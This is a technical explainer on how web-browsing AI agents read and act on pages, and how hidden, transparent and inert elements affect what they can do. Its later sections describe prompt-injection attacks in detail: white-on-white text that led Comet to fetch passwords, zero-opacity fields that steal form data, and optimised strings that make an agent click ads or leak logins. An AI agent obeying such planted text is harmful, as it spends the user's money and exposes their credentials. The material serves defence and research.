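# Hidden and inert page elements: limiting what web-browsing AI agents can act on

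## How an agent reads a web page and acts on it

A web-browsing AI agent is a language model, plus the code around it, that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It follows links, fills in forms and presses buttons, often in accounts the user has already logged into. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) classes Perplexity's Comet as an agent that runs inside a browser, and the framework Browser Use as one that controls an ordinary browser from outside.

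Web pages contain many things that a person cannot see or use, such as collapsed menus, controls behind an open dialog, form fields that carry data for the server, text meant only for screen readers (programs that read a page aloud for blind users), and sometimes text planted by an attacker. People rarely encounter these because the browser does not draw them or does not deliver clicks to them. An agent can encounter all of them because it may receive the page as text rather than as a picture, and its clicks do not have to come from a mouse.

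Ordinary code, called the harness, shows the model the page and carries out the actions the model chooses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to hands on a keyboard and mouse. In the guide's loop, the developer sends the model a task and the model returns a list of actions. The harness runs them in order, captures the new screen and sends it back, and this repeats until the model requests no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* similarly gives Claude 17 tools, such as `screenshot` and `left_click`, and the developer's application runs every call. Iqbal wants the limits on an agent to sit in this code because an `if` statement, unlike a model, cannot be persuaded by text on a page.

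### What the browser builds

The browser turns a page's HTML into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. An element is in the DOM whether or not it appears on screen. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* divides Chrome's rendering pipeline into twelve stages, four of which matter here. In the style stage, the browser applies the page's CSS rules to determine properties such as colour and opacity. In layout, it gives the elements a size and a position. Paint produces a list of drawing instructions, and in the draw stage the graphics processor produces the pixels. Elements can become invisible at different stages. One with the style `display: none` gets no box at layout, another may get a box ten thousand pixels to the left of the window, and a third may have a normal size and position but an opacity of zero.

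The browser also builds a second structure from the DOM, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar tools. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each object in the tree: a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state such as checked or expanded. The tree often records what can be done with an element too. The browser leaves out of the tree anything that the page's styles hide from everyone and anything that the page's author has removed with the `aria-hidden` attribute. According to MDN's *ARIA*, this attribute suits decoration and repeated text, and does not change what appears on screen.

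A page's author can also change how the accessibility tree describes an element that stays in it. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2026), the draft standard for this part of the browser, gives the example of an ordinary text field to which the author adds the role of spin button (a number field with up and down arrows). The browser must then report the field as a spin button. The tree therefore combines what the browser computes from the page with what the author declares about it, which matters if someone wants to use the tree as a list of what an agent may do.

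Clicks travel the other way, from a point on the screen to an element in the DOM. The procedure that finds the element is hit testing. Harrelson follows a click on a link inside an embedded frame:

1. The browser's main process makes a rough test to find which frame lies under the pointer, and forwards the click to the process that runs that frame.
2. That process tests again, precisely this time, to find the element.
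3. It fires a click event, so that the page's scripts can react.
4. If no script cancels the event, the browser follows the link.

Hit testing also depends on whether an element can receive input. A conformance test on Searchfox, a search site for Firefox's source code, puts two boxes on the same spot and has the browser look up the element at the centre. The browser returns the upper box. The test then makes the upper box inert, which means the browser skips it when targeting user input, and the same lookup returns the lower box, although the upper one still covers it. According to Chrome for Developers' *RenderingNG deep-dive*, Chrome updates all its rendering data before a hit test, so the result reflects the page at the moment of the click.

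### What the model receives and what it sends back

Harness developers rarely pass the model the DOM itself because it is so large. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which reports on a year of running a commercial browser agent, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)". The field takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two entries in a page snapshot, the text version of a page that a harness prepares for the model.

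Most snapshots start from the accessibility tree and add an identifier to each entry. The documentation page *Snapshots* for Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation tool, shows a link as `link "Active" [ref=e21]`. To click it, the model sends the command `browser_click` with `e21` as its target, and the harness finds the element with that identifier and clicks it. Playwright gives an identifier to every node that the tree exposes, including headings and list items, so having an identifier does not mean that an element does anything.

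The model usually receives only a selection of what is on a page, and two harnesses can describe the same page to it differently. The harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) drops every node that is off-screen, not displayed or covered by something else, and then every node without an identifier. *Region4Web* (2026) builds on BrowserGym, a research toolkit that takes the tree from Chrome's debugging interface and removes entries with no accessible content. Region4Web keeps some of the wrapper elements that BrowserGym removes, because they show which items belong together, and it fetches a link's address from the DOM when the link has no name.

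A snapshot can also become outdated when the page changes. Vardanyan describes a page that redraws itself and replaces a "Cancel" button with a "Delete" button that has the same identifier, 10. His harness puts a version number in front of each identifier and rejects any action that refers to an older version of the page. Playwright returns an error for an outdated identifier, with a suggestion to take a new snapshot.

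With a screenshot, the model specifies a point on the screen instead of an identifier. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses only screenshots for its main results because many applications expose no clean structured data. A screenshot may be the only useful view of applications such as Google Sheets and Figma, which draw their own picture and expose few separate controls. However, clicks based on screenshots can be imprecise. When Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, it often picked the wrong day in a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, though newer models may well do better. Many agents use both screenshots and snapshots. Vardanyan's agent works from snapshots and takes a screenshot when the snapshot falls short, and OpenAI now offers developers one toolset for screenshots and mouse actions and another for page text and controls.

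### Why the views disagree

Iqbal's explanation is that agents use views of the page designed for others. The screenshot is meant for people, the DOM for scripts, and the accessibility tree for assistive technology. Each view suits its original purpose. Scripts need the DOM to include unopened menus, a person looking at a screen doesn't need to see the fields that a form silently sends to the server, and a screen-reader user gains nothing from hearing the same button twice.

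An agent that treats any one of these views as a complete list of what it can do will make errors that depend on the view. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for site owners, Kulikowski and More describe a `<div>` that styles and a script have turned into a working button. An agent that reads the DOM may see only a container. In a screenshot it sees a button but can't tell what the button will do. Iqbal adds the example of a hidden form input, which is missing from the accessibility tree even though the browser submits it with the rest of the form. An agent can't determine from any of the three views whether a person could use a given control at that moment. The browser determines this when input arrives, using hit testing for a click and focus for the keyboard.

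### An example: a checkout page

Suppose a shop has a checkout page with these elements:

- a "Place order" button in plain view;
- a cookie dialog, which the shop opens as a modal dialog, so that the browser makes everything else on the page inert until the user answers. It covers only the middle of the window, and the "Place order" button stays in sight;
- a text field called "Delivery notes" with an opacity of zero;
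- a link, "Skip to payment", that only screen-reader users are meant to come across. The shop has moved it far off the left edge of the window, with the kind of style rule found in web.dev's *Hiding and updating content*;
- a second "Place order" button in a bar at the bottom of the window, with `aria-hidden` set so that screen-reader users do not meet the button twice. MDN advises against the attribute on anything that can take keyboard focus, and this shop has ignored the advice.

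All five are in the DOM throughout. The other views differ, and they change when the dialog closes.

| Element | Visible on screen | In the accessibility tree, dialog open | In the accessibility tree, dialog closed | A mouse click reaches it, dialog closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place order" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cookie dialog | while open | yes | no | no |
| "Delivery notes" field | no | no | yes | yes |
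| "Skip to payment" link | no | no | yes | no |
| Duplicate "Place order" | yes | no | no | yes |

While the dialog is open, a screenshot is misleading about the main button. WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the HTML Standard, says that browsers by default give no lasting visual sign that an element is inert. Unless the dialog dims the page behind it, "Place order" looks ready to press. Once the user has dismissed the dialog, an unfiltered snapshot of the remaining controls would look like this:

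```
- textbox "Delivery notes" [ref=e7]
- link "Skip to payment" [ref=e8]
- button "Place order" [ref=e9]
```

A sighted user can see only one of these three controls. The user can also see and press the second button, but it is not among them.

### Three ways to go wrong

The agent may read text that the user cannot see. Suppose an advertiser's script has changed the label of the "Delivery notes" field into an instruction to send the parcel to a different address. The user sees a blank space, but the model receives the instruction. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in content the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Vardanyan reports that the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, hid instructions for Comet in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. If a user asked only for a summary of the page, Comet could start fetching one-time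 passwords from the user's email. Hidden text is often harmless, though. "Skip to payment", for example, is there to help people and could help an agent too.

An agent can also fail by acting on a control that the user could not have used. While the cookie dialog is open, nobody can press "Place order" with a mouse or reach it with the keyboard. A harness that builds its list from the DOM will still offer the button to the model. If the harness then triggers the click in code, without hit testing, the order goes through before the user has answered the dialog. Vardanyan warns that agents may click background elements in this way when the snapshot does not reflect which layer is on top. His sample code for explaining identifiers shows how easily this happens. It collects every button element in the document and later calls the click method on the chosen one, without checking at either step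 whether a person could reach the button. If the harness had sent a mouse click to the button's position instead, hit testing would have kept the click from reaching the button.

After the dialog closes, a person could tab into the "Delivery notes" field and type without noticing, so the field is usable under the browser's rules. An agent that follows those rules will avoid the blocked button but not this field.

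The opposite error is to withhold a control from the agent that the user could use. Any snapshot that follows the accessibility tree omits the duplicate button, though a person can click it. Siteimprove's *Included in the accessibility tree* notes that elements of this kind can also be reached from the keyboard. The omission matters little here because the first button does the same thing. If the shop had put `aria-hidden` on its only order button, the agent could not finish the purchase from the snapshot. Filters can also remove usable controls. One that drops off-screen elements removes "Skip to payment", which a screen-reader user can follow. Kulikowski and More caution that an agent's visual analysis may discard controls that are under a transparent overlay or smaller than 8 square pixels.

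A refused control leaves the user's task unfinished, while the other two failures can lose the user money or expose passwords. Refusals still affect safety, because a developer whose agent keeps getting stuck will want to add controls to the list, and each addition risks letting blocked ones back in. A sighted person with a mouse and a blind person with a screen reader can also use different parts of the checkout page, so a harness has to match what one or both of them can use.

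### Limits on reading and limits on acting

Limiting what reaches the model is separate from limiting what the harness will carry out, so a system can have one limit without the other.

If the harness deletes "Delivery notes" from the snapshot, the model never sees the planted sentence. But the field is still part of the form, and when the agent presses "Place order" the browser sends whatever the field contains. The HTML Standard states that controls in a section with the `hidden` attribute still submit, and a field at zero opacity does too. If the harness instead refuses to type into the field but leaves its label in the snapshot, the model reads the instruction and can follow it using the visible address box, which it is allowed to fill in. Iqbal calls such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority on behalf of content that has none.

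Some filters limit both what the model can read and what it can act on. When a harness drops a node from the snapshot, the model loses the node's text and identifier. This prevents the model from acting on the node only if it has to name an identifier to do so. A model that works from screenshots can name any point in the window, including one on an element missing from the snapshot. Vardanyan considers coordinates much harder to police for this reason. With a snapshot, the harness can block a click on anything labelled "refund" or "delete" until it has explicit confirmation. Iqbal's own harness limits actions without removing text. It refuses to click a plain heading that is not part of a link or button, regardless of the heading's wording.

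## What each way of hiding or disabling an element blocks

The example shop hid three controls, using zero opacity, an off-screen position and `aria-hidden`, and blocked a fourth with a modal dialog. Site authors can also use other methods, and each blocks different things. The table covers thirteen methods, based on the standards for HTML, CSS and ARIA (the attributes that describe a page to assistive technology). Each row describes the effect of one method alone on a button or a named text field inside a form. In a script click, code calls the element's click method without a pointer or hit testing.

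| Method | Drawn | Found by hit testing | Focusable | In the accessibility tree | Found by find-in-page | Responds to a script click | Submitted with its form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `display: none` | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| `visibility: hidden` | no, but keeps its space | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| `opacity: 0` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Off-screen or clipped | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
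| Covered by another element | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `pointer-events: none` | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden form input | no | no | no | no | no | event fires, nothing else happens | yes |
| `hidden="until-found"` | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `disabled` | yes | yes, but the click does nothing | no | yes, as disabled | yes | no | no |
| `aria-disabled` | yes | yes | yes | yes, as disabled | yes | yes | yes |
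| `aria-hidden` | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `inert` | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Behind a modal dialog | yes, where nothing covers it | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Only `disabled` keeps a field's value out of the submitted form, and only `disabled` makes the click method do nothing. A harness that calls that method can therefore press a button that the site has hidden or blocked in almost any other way.

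The hit-testing column describes what browsers do, because no standard defines ordinary hit testing. The CSS Working Group, which writes the CSS standards, acknowledges this in its draft on user interfaces. It says that browsers agree on the obvious cases but that there are "countless nuances and corner cases". Developers whose agents encounter unusual layouts have to test those layouts in the browser they use.

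### Rows that are easy to misread

`aria-hidden` takes a button out of the accessibility tree but leaves it fully usable, as with the shop's second "Place order" button. A harness that assumes nobody can use a control missing from the tree will be wrong about every such button. With `aria-disabled`, a screen reader announces the button as unavailable, but the browser still delivers clicks to it, and the button works unless the site's own script checks for the attribute.

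Zero opacity changes only how an element looks, so the shop's invisible "Delivery notes" field appeared in the snapshot and could still take clicks and typing. Dropping every transparent control would be a mistake, because designers often draw their own checkbox or file picker and lay the real control over it at zero opacity for the user to click.

A mouse cannot reach a control that is off-screen, covered or set to `pointer-events: none`, but the keyboard can reach all three. WebKit's *Non-interactive Elements with the inert attribute*, a post from the makers of Safari's browser engine, warns that a user can still tab to an element with `pointer-events: none` and operate it. Elements inside it inherit the property, but any of them can turn clicks back on, and the outer element's scripts then receive those clicks too. A harness therefore can't assume that everything in a panel ignores clicks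 just because its container has `pointer-events: none`.

Browsers submit hidden form inputs (those with type `hidden`), but neither the screen nor the accessibility tree shows them. Sites use them for things like order numbers and the tokens that prove a form came from the site itself. A user would need the browser's developer tools to change one, but an agent that can run code in the page can do it in one line. Browsers also submit ordinary text fields hidden with CSS, which some sites use as traps for bots that fill in every field.

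The HTML `hidden` attribute doesn't guarantee that an element is hidden. Browsers usually implement it as a style, and WHATWG warns that a site's own CSS can override it. For example, a rule that gives every element `display: block` makes all the hidden content visible, even though the attribute is still in place. A harness therefore has to check the computed style instead of the attribute.

With the value `until-found`, the `hidden` attribute hides content from view, but the browser's find-in-page search and links to a spot within the page can still reach it. When a search matches, the browser fires a `beforematch` event, removes the attribute and scrolls to the text. An agent that uses the browser's search can therefore make previously unreachable controls usable. Browsers that don't support the value treat it like `display: none`.

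`disabled` is the strongest method in the table but has the narrowest range, because it works only on form controls and not on links. W3C's *HTML 5.2* (2016), an older draft of the standard, uses the same definition of "disabled" for both which elements can take focus and which match `:disabled`, the selector that styles and scripts use to find disabled elements.

### How inert came into HTML

The `inert` attribute blocks a whole section of a page at once. According to WICG, a W3C community group for early proposals, the standard needed a notion of inertness to describe how an open `dialog` element blocks the page behind it. The attribute then let developers block content in the same way without a dialog. The standard's editors later removed it. WICG says this was because `dialog` seemed to cover the attribute's only use, while WebKit attributes the removal to a lack of adoption.

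alice (2016), in *“inert” attribute*, proposed bringing it back, mainly for the sake of keyboard users. Marcy Sutton, a web developer, described the alternative in the same discussion. To block a region, a script had to visit every focusable element in it, change its `tabindex` (the attribute that controls keyboard order) and restore the original values afterwards. WICG also had uses in mind that `dialog` handled badly or not at all, and off-screen menus are a typical one.

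Chrome 102 and Safari 15.5 shipped the `inert` attribute in 2022. Firefox took longer, partly because its developers first had to remove inert content from the accessibility tree, as Jamie explained in *Remove inert subtrees from the accessibility tree*. They did this by treating it much like content with `visibility: hidden`. Firefox 112 was the last of the three to add support, and MDN's *HTMLElement* dates support across current browsers to April 2023.

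### Where a click on an inert element goes

When Boxhall (2021) asked W3C's technical review group to review the inert attribute in February 2021, the rule was that a browser must behave "as if the node was absent" when deciding which element receives a user's input. For example, in a W3C (2018) draft, if a user clicks an inert paragraph in the middle of a page, the click event fires on the page's body instead of the paragraph.

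This leaves open what should happen when another control lies underneath. Alice Boxhall, who was leading the work at Google, had Chrome send the click only to the elements that contain the inert one. In *Intent to Ship* (Boxhall, 2021), she argued that users could otherwise click things hidden under something opaque. She also conceded that, in her version, a transparent inert layer would block working buttons that the user could see. Emilio Cobos Álvarez of Mozilla objected to special click behaviour that CSS had no way to express. Boxhall then found that other changes to Chrome had broken her code, and she dropped her approach.

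The rule that resulted is the one browsers follow now. Hit testing treats an inert element as if it had `pointer-events: none`, so the click falls through to whatever lies beneath. The CSS Working Group lists the other effects:

- the user cannot select the text;
- editable content behaves as if it were not editable;
- find-in-page should skip the content, although a browser may let the user override this;
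- the element generally cannot take focus, and the browser does not expose it to assistive technology.

If an agent works from screenshots and its model picks a point on an inert button, the harness may press a different control underneath that doesn't appear in the screenshot. This would not happen with a disabled button, which swallows the click, as Matt Falkenhagen noted in a WebKit bug report (2013).

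Modal dialogs, such as the shop's cookie dialog, use the same mechanism, which starts when a site's script opens a `dialog` element with `showModal()`. If several modal dialogs are open, only the topmost one stays usable. A modal dialog still works inside an inert section because it does not inherit inertness from the elements around it.

Many web pop-ups are ordinary elements placed on top of the page, perhaps with a grey layer behind them, rather than modal dialogs in this sense. They look like modal dialogs in a screenshot, but the page behind them belongs in the "covered" row of the table. A mouse can't reach the buttons on that page. The keyboard still can, and the snapshot will still list them, unless the site has done extra work to prevent it.

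### Why inert does not stop code

The steps of the click method are in WHATWG-CN, a partly translated mirror of an older edition of the HTML Standard:

1. If the element is a disabled form control, stop.
2. If a call to this method is already under way on the element, stop.
3. Mark the element as having a click in progress.
4. Fire a click event at the element, flagged as untrusted, meaning that it did not come from a user.
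5. Remove the mark.

The first step of the `click()` method tests whether the element is `disabled`. No step tests whether the element is inert, whether the browser has drawn it or whether something covers it. WHATWG's edition of the HTML standard for web developers describes the method as acting as if the element had been clicked, and this is true even of an inert button, which a user can't click.

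In the same mirror, the steps for moving focus stop if the target is inert, whether a script or a user started them. A script therefore can't focus an inert field by calling `focus()`, although it can still press an inert button by calling `click()`. It can also set the value of an inert text field without focusing it, and the browser will submit that value with the form.

Even `disabled` doesn't block every click, because a script can build its own click event and dispatch it at the element instead of calling the click method. Domenic Denicola, an editor of the HTML Standard, pointed out in WebKit (2020) that an event dispatched this way should always reach the page's click handlers, even if the element is disabled. According to saschanaz (2020), a disabled checkbox should stay unchanged after a mouse click, a call to the click method or a click on its label, but a dispatched event should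 tick it.

The rule that blocks users' clicks on disabled controls is in the HTML Standard's text on forms, but the specification that governs click events has no matching rule. Kacmarcik (2026), in *Define that click doesn't fire on disabled elements*, reopened a 2014 request to add one there.

`inert` works this way by design. The attribute is aimed at users, and WHATWG describes inert commands as "inoperable to users". Checking for it inside the click method would protect nobody, because a site's own scripts could remove the attribute at any time. This design made sense when the only code running in a page came from the site or a browser extension. An agent breaks that assumption because it acts for a user and may do so through code. Its harness then has the powers of a script, and the site's inert sections don't restrict it.

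Before clicking a button, a harness can test for inertness by checking which element the browser returns at the button's position, or whether the button is in the accessibility tree, though the second check can't distinguish `inert` from `aria-hidden`. Looking for the `inert` attribute on the button isn't enough, because the attribute may be on a surrounding element, and everything behind a modal dialog is inert without any attribute. The shared browser tests listed at Searchfox also rule out the `:disabled` selector, which inert elements don't match, and computed style, which doesn't show that hit testing skips them.

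### Inertness set from CSS

Since 2025, page authors have also been able to make content inert with the CSS property `interactivity`, which takes the values `auto` and `inert`, in browsers that support it. A typical use is a carousel, a row of pages that the user scrolls sideways, where only the page in view should respond. MDN's *interactivity CSS property* has an example in which a scroll-driven animation makes each page inert as it leaves the frame. A user or an agent can therefore make a live control inert by scrolling.

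Early versions of the property could also undo inertness. Atkins (2024) drafted a value that switched off inertness for a given element, but ordinary styles still could not override the `inert` attribute. Under the Chrome 135 plan in *Intent to Ship* (Rahatekar, 2025), the property could make content active again inside an element with that attribute, which had previously made everything inside it inert. W3C's technical review group asked Google to wait two weeks while it discussed its concerns about the wider set of carousel features. Google's Rick Byers declined, saying that Google had asked for feedback more than a month earlier and that changes could still follow after release.

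In May 2025, the CSS Working Group's *Support setting offscreen content inert* discussion ended with a resolution that setting the `interactivity` property on something already inert does not change its inertness. Chromium's *Don't allow interactivity to escape inertness* changed Chrome to match. A stylesheet can now make content inert but cannot undo inertness that something else has set, which is better for anyone who relies on inertness as a boundary.

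Browser support is still uneven, and MDN classes the property as experimental. One of the WPT tests that browser makers share, *CSS Basic User Interface Test*, checks that `interactivity: inert` blocks clicks. In May 2026, Firefox's copy still listed that check as an expected failure. The same carousel can therefore give an agent more controls it can use in Firefox than in Chrome.

### The dispute over visible inert content

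`inert` removes content from the accessibility tree without changing how it looks, so a sighted user may be able to read a paragraph that a screen-reader user cannot find. WHATWG tells authors to use the attribute only on content that is also visually obscured, but people disagree about whether authors will do so.

The worry goes back to the 2016 proposal. A participant, stuartpb, predicted that developers would use `inert` as a handy way to switch off clicks and would apply it to important text without realising that they were hiding it from blind users. He thought that many of the proposed uses resembled disabled form controls, which browsers do expose to screen readers. Boxhall argued for the attribute in 2021, saying that developers too often think only of the mouse and that `inert` blocks everyone's input equally. She agreed that exposing inert content to screen readers, and leaving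 its handling to them, would be a good addition, but did not think it should delay the release.

The CSS property revived the argument. Its supporters wanted to make some visible content inert, such as the edge of the next carousel page or the lower cards in a stack. Teh (2025), who works on accessibility in Firefox, called this "a footgun at best, a potentially catastrophic accessibility failure at worst". He accepted that the HTML attribute carries the same danger, but thought the danger was greater in CSS because web developers use CSS for appearance and seldom think about meaning, and because one rule can affect many elements in ways that are hard to foresee. If text becomes inert by mistake, nothing on the screen changes, so the developer won't notice. Teh preferred a property that would also obscure the content, so that everyone could see the mistake.

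Teh also objected that authors could undo inertness on one child element and leave the large area around it inaccessible, but the May 2025 resolution addressed that. His main point still holds, and WebKit's tutorial supports it. The tutorial builds a carousel and makes the inactive slides inert, fading them to 60 per cent opacity, which leaves them readable. If the engineers who implement the attribute present this as good practice, ordinary developers will probably do the same.

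An agent that reads snapshots misses inert content, just as a screen-reader user does. Suppose a shop makes its order summary inert while it recalculates the delivery charge. The user can see a total, but the agent's snapshot doesn't include one, so the agent may press "Place order" without having read the price. A screenshot would show the total but not that the section is inert.

### Bugs in the browsers

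A browser must handle inertness separately in its code for hit testing, focus, text search and the accessibility tree, so any one of these can have a bug that the others don't.

The bug that matters most for agents was in Safari, where Wilcox (2024), in *AX*, reported that VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, could read and move through an embedded frame inside an inert element as if the `inert` attribute were not there. The standard requires everything in such a frame to be inert too. About three weeks after the report, WebKit's developers committed a fix that also covered frames hidden with `visibility: hidden`. Until then, a harness that built its snapshot from Safari's accessibility tree could have shown the model text and controls that the site had blocked. This is a concern because embedded frames often hold advertisements and other third-party content.

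Chrome's text search used to match text inside inert elements because the function that decides which content to skip never checked for inertness. The test case in Chromium's *Make sure that the inert element and its subtree cannot be searchable* is an inert block containing the words "Do not find me please". A script that searched the page for "me" got a match. The fault also caused some of the shared tests to fail. It exposed text but did not make any control usable.

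Timing also affects what inertness blocks. If an element has keyboard focus when it becomes inert, it should lose that focus. Chrome removes the focus only at the next repaint, so a test at Searchfox waits until then to check. Brufau's *Tabbing with inert iframe* tests a related case that the standard allows. A user cannot tab into an inert frame from outside, but if focus is already inside, they can keep tabbing within the frame or leave it. Firefox's copy of the test lists two expected failures. The title of another shared test, WPT's *Inert doesn't prevent initiated click from changing form control*, describes a further exception, for a click that began before the control became inert.

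When an action opens a modal dialog, the browser may take a moment to move the focus. A person rarely notices this delay, but a harness can send actions so quickly that a key press meant for the previously focused field arrives before the focus moves. Waiting for a repaint and checking the focus again before typing prevents this.

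## Attacks that use elements the user cannot see

Most web pages combine material from several parties. A shop's checkout page may contain the shop's text, code from a library maintained by strangers, an advertisement, and reviews by anyone with an account. A user who trusts the shop has not chosen to trust the others, but the agent reads all of it together. *Mind the Web* (2025) focuses on attackers who control only this third-party material, because they need no access to the agent and can wait for it to visit.

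### Who can place a hidden element

The table shows what each party can put in a page, what it could already take from a human visitor, and what more it could gain from an agent.

| Party | Can add to the page | Can already take from a person | Can gain from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | anything | whatever the person types there | the user's full instructions, data from other sites, unwanted purchases |
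| Author of a script that runs in the page | anything, once the script loads | whatever the person types there | the same as the site owner |
| Advertiser in an embedded frame | text and controls inside the frame | whatever the person types into the ad | text from the surrounding page, clicks on the ad |
| Commenter | text, sometimes links or images | little, unless the person follows a link | clicks on links, actions in the user's account |

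Site owners who plant text for agents do not always mean harm. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, suggest that a chess site could plant text that makes agents refuse to play, so that people could not use them to cheat. An owner could also use planted text to make every visiting agent open the owner's blog or follow the owner's social media account.

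Scripts give attackers a less obvious route into a site, because developers build sites with libraries that other people write. *EIA* (Liao, Mo et al., 2024) considers a site whose honest developers have installed a contaminated library, and cites the backdoor that someone hid in XZ, a library used widely in Linux. A dishonest developer at the site could also add the malicious code directly.

An advertisement usually sits in an embedded frame from a different web address. A browser rule called the same-origin policy stops scripts in that frame from reading the page around it, but an agent may read both. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven browsers with AI agents tested in early 2026, describes how a malicious ad could get an agent to copy text out of a sensitive page. The separation between ad and page then depends on how well the agent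 resists prompt injection. *AdInject* (2025) also studies attacks through ads, and in *DoomArena* (2025) the attacker buys banner space and hides text in labels meant for screen readers.

Attackers who can only post comments have the fewest options, because sites normally strip scripts and form fields from what users post, but they can still post text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for injections in a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, mainly static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections, and found evidence of real attacks.

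*Harness Matters* (2026) tests malicious pages with three goals: getting the agent to enter private information, download a suspicious file, or grant a permission such as camera access. Several of the attacks found on live sites in 2026 were requests for money.

### Hidden text and hidden controls

An attacker can hide text that changes what the agent decides to do, or hide a control that captures a click or some data while the agent does what the user asked. The example shop's invisible "Delivery notes" field could serve either purpose. Its label could contain an instruction to redirect the parcel, as before, or a request for a card number, which an agent trying to pay may then type into the hidden field.

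Refusing to type into invisible fields protects only the card number. Removing the field and its label from the snapshot helps in both cases, because a hidden field also needs a label that leads the model to choose it. Hidden controls that collect clicks may work without influencing the model's choice, for example when an overlay appears after the agent reads the page but before it clicks.

The attacker has to hide the text from people but not from the agent, and which methods work depends on how the harness builds its snapshot. Attackers often don't know which harness a visiting agent will use, so some try many methods at once. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies 22 techniques on live sites. One page, a scam advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 injection attempts, and the attackers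 had labelled their methods in the code.

One attack method used text in the same colour as the background. The browser treats this as ordinary visible text, which can be clicked and appears in the accessibility tree, so a harness can detect it only by comparing colours. Another method used a script to draw text on a canvas, where the text has no element of its own to check.

### The Environmental Injection Attack

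In 2024, Liao and colleagues devised the Environmental Injection Attack, an early test of hidden form fields. The models they used are now long out of date, but the attack's design shows what a hidden field can and can't do.

They attacked SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two stages. First, the model uses a screenshot to describe the next step in words, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. Then it also receives the page's HTML and picks the element to use. The researchers tested the attack on 177 steps that involved personal data. These steps came from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, and were run on saved copies of the pages.

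For each step, the attack added either a new form or a copy of the real field, with a label that read like ordinary guidance. The added element had an opacity of zero. When the agent typed into it and then paused for a second, a script sent the text to the attacker and removed the element so the agent could continue its task.

With GPT-4V, the strongest of the three models tested, a copied field captured the data in 70 per cent of steps when placed just above the real field, 25 per cent when just below it, and 4 per cent when at the very bottom of the page. New forms were less sensitive to position and captured it slightly more often on average, in 44 to 45 per cent of steps against 38 per cent for copies.

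Liao and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that more capable models may also be more vulnerable. The weakest model fell for at most 16 per cent of the attacks, but it completed only 10 per cent of the steps correctly when nobody was attacking it. It would rarely fill in a malicious field because it can rarely fill in any field.

The 70 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of the added danger of agents than it seems. An attacker who can run a script in the page can read a name or card number from the real field, whether a person or an agent types it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the new danger is the theft of the user's whole request. An instruction to book a particular flight on a particular date may never appear in full on the page, so an ordinary malicious script could not collect it.

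At zero opacity, the attack never stole the user's full request. SeeAct based what it typed on the screenshot, which looked normal, and the hidden field could only change where the text went. At an opacity of 0.2, GPT-4V could read the faint text, and the success rate reached 16 per cent. The attack still never obtained the full request from the other two models.

VirusTotal, a service that scans files and pages for malware, flagged none of the altered pages, because the attack consisted mostly of harmless-looking sentences. Three versions of a warning about prompt injection, each added to the agent's instructions, barely changed the attack's success rate. After a theft, the agent usually performed its next step correctly, so a user watching only the results would have had little reason to suspect anything.

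Liao and colleagues argue against removing every zero-opacity element as a defence, because many legitimate elements start out transparent and fade in, and removing them would break pages. This is a good argument against deleting such elements permanently, but a weaker one against refusing to type into a text field while it is transparent, since the field would pass the check once it had faded in. A rule that tests for exactly zero would also miss the version of the attack at 0.2 opacity, so the harness needs a threshold, and any threshold will catch some faint but legitimate text.

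A person supervising the agent might have caught some of these attacks, because the automated insertion often left odd white gaps where the transparent fields took up space. But the researchers also produced five examples in which the altered page looked nearly identical to the original.

### Text optimised for a particular model

Johnson and colleagues used hidden text to control which action an agent took. Their agent combined BrowserGym with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and read each page through the accessibility tree. They used an algorithm, rather than persuasive writing, to find a string that would make the model output a chosen command, such as a click on a particular link.

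The algorithm repeatedly replaces parts of the string and keeps the changes that make the command more likely. To make one string work for many users, the researchers minimised its total loss over a set of different requests:

−Σ log p(chosen command | page and request, with the string inserted)

The researchers used 25 requests for each of five real websites and then tested the string on 200 requests per site. It worked at least 83 per cent of the time on every site. The rate was lowest on a brewery tour site, where the string made the agent click a banner ad, as an advertiser might want. The string failed more often when the user's request had one obvious answer, such as clicking the site's logo.

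In a harder test, the researchers imagined a malicious browser extension that adds the same text to every login page a user visits. They optimised the text on eight pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent leaked both the username and password on three of the eleven, and at least one of the two on six.

The attack is seriously limited in practice because the search needs access to the model's internal weights. The strings that worked on Llama-3.1 failed on Llama-2 and a Mistral model. The researchers note that an attacker could optimise against several models at once, but they did not test this against the closed models behind most commercial agents.

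Optimised strings usually look like gibberish, so an attacker has a stronger reason to hide them than to hide a plausible sentence. The researchers suggest hiding them with transparent text or CSS, or in a link's address. However, `display: none` would not work against an agent that reads the accessibility tree, because it would hide the string from the model too.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against hidden form fields before releasing it widely. *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis by the security firm Zenity Labs, explains that the extension injects scripts into pages to read the DOM, extract content, click, and fill in forms. It can therefore reach fields that a person can't see.

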